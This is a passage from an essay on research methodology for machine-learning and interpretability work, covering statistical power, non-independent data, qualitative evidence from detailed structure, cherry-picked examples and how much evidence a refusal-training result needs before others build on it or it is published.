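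How easily she can get more data depends on which data she needs. If the six-point gain and the rate at which the two models disagree stayed the same, about 530 questions would bring the paired p-value below .001, and the models might answer them in minutes. To make a claim about the recipe rather than just these two models, she would need about nine training runs of each version, assuming the same gain and a standard deviation of 3 points between runs.

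Bogdan himself warns that most violations of a test's assumptions do little harm, but treating related data as independent can ruin the result. He recorded a small reasoning model's internal activity at more than 10,000 tokens in its responses to 50 questions. A simple classifier could tell which response a token came from over 90% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. A classifier trained to predict from this activity whether the model's final answer was right might therefore only learn to recognize the 50 responses. A researcher would need more responses to fix this, since more tokens from the same 50 wouldn't help.

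In one of his own studies, Bogdan therefore calculated a separate correlation for each of 20 responses instead of pooling more than 100,000 data points. The correlation was positive for 18 of them. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4 times in 10,000. The pooled data could have produced a tiny p-value even if only 11 of the 20 correlations had been positive, a split that could easily happen by chance.

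### When a detailed pattern is evidence

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue that some results are convincing without any statistics. They work on interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, and think the field is too young for researchers to know what to measure. Researchers can put careful error bars on a number that doesn't track the property they care about. In Olah and Jermyn's own work, summary statistics made one training method look promising, but when they inspected what the model had learned, they found that the statistics were misleading.

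Olah and Jermyn propose looking for what they call the signal of structure, a pattern too complex to come from noise, the measuring instrument or anything else except the object under study. When Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope in the 17th century, no lens flaw could have produced such a detailed picture. The evidence would have been just as strong if he had looked at hundreds of dull specimens first. They see the same kind of evidence in the weights connecting curve detectors, the parts of an image-recognition network that respond to curved lines.

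The argument fails if the structure could have come from somewhere else. Saliency maps, which supposedly highlight the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision, can look very detailed, but Olah and Jermyn point out that some methods mostly reproduce the structure of the original image. One way to check is to make the same map using a network with random weights. If the pattern is still there, training didn't produce it.

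A striking example also doesn't show how common something is. If only 5% of a network's 1,000 internal features have a clear meaning, a researcher still has 50 clear ones from which to pick ten for a figure, and the figure would look the same if 90% were clear. Ten features chosen at random would usually include at most one clear feature if 5% were clear, and about nine if 90% were. Nanda therefore suggests showing random examples alongside the selected ones, unless the claim is only that at least one example exists.

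In the running example, one impressive refusal shows that the new version can refuse a particular request, but showing that it refuses more often than the old version requires counting refusals from both.

### What the disagreements depend on

Much of the conflict between speed and rigor disappears when runs are short. Suppose a researcher has one machine that can train models for 16 hours a night. The table shows the smallest true gain she could detect in one night with 80% power at the 5% level, if the run-to-run SD is 3 points and she has to estimate it from the same runs.

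| Length of one run | Runs of each version per night | Smallest detectable gain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 2 | 17 points |
| 2 hours | 4 | 7 points |
| 1 hour | 8 | 4.5 points |
| 30 minutes | 16 | 3.1 points |

Shortening experiments, as Perez advises, makes them easier to repeat. But shorter training can increase the variation between runs, and a method that does well in a short run may fall behind in a longer one.

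The size of the effect matters just as much. Olah and Jermyn discuss patterns too clear to be mistaken for noise, and Perez's chat messages work best for behaviors that are easy to see. Bogdan is more concerned with effects that an experiment can barely detect. In the Greek experiments, one run was enough to show that fine-tuning shortened the model's reasoning, but three runs were too few to explain its accuracy.

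A result also needs stronger evidence if other people will rely on it, because checking it first becomes more valuable. The usual explanation, that more work is wasted if the result is false, is incomplete. If 20 teams build on the result, they waste 20 times as much work as one team if it is false, but they also gain 20 times as much if it is real, so the probability needed to proceed, L/(G + L), stays the same. In the earlier example with a 15-day follow-up, repeating the experiment added 5.7 days of expected value before subtracting the day it took. For 20 teams, it would add 114 days and still take only one.

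### Three decisions

Suppose the researcher has one day to find out whether the new recipe is worth a second day of work. She can try the idea in a chat window, train one pair of models, and read the models' answers to see what produced any gain. Perez, Steinhardt, Nanda and Chan could all accept this plan. A p-value below .001 across training runs would be the wrong goal, but she could test both models on more questions if that takes only a few minutes.

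If she has two months, she should spend the first week or so in the same way, because she will probably change the recipe several times, and repeated runs of an abandoned version would tell her little about the next one. She should repeat the experiment when other work is about to depend on it, for example before she builds a dataset with the new model. After a gain of exactly 6 points, the effect was only 23% likely to be real, so if she spends 30 days building on it, she will waste 23 of them on average. With two-hour runs, she can train four new models with each recipe in one night. A result significant at the 5% level would raise the probability that the effect is real to about 80%, and a result that isn't significant would lower it to about 10%.

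If she then wants to publish the claim that her recipe makes models refuse harmful requests more reliably, even the researchers who value speed would ask for more work. Perez allows two to four weeks or more for a paper, partly because writing it reveals missing experiments. Carlini recommends multiple trials and controls for other explanations, and has spent several hours on experiments just to change "sometimes" to "usually" in a paper. Nanda advises checking at least 75% of the experiments in a paper and, where possible, rewriting the most important ones from scratch. He also warns that researchers tend to put more effort into their new method than into the baseline.

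She would need about 12 runs of each version, instead of five, to have an 80% chance of getting a p-value below .001 for a true gain of 6 points. With two-hour runs, that takes three nights. But 12 runs on one base model can't show that the recipe works on others, so she might do better to accept a larger p-value and divide the runs between two base models. She should also use a second judge, publish a random sample of answers and report how many recipes she tried.

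The wording of a safety claim also affects how much evidence it needs. A researcher can show that a safeguard is breakable with one successful attack that others can reproduce, but she needs the many varied attacks described earlier to show that it holds.
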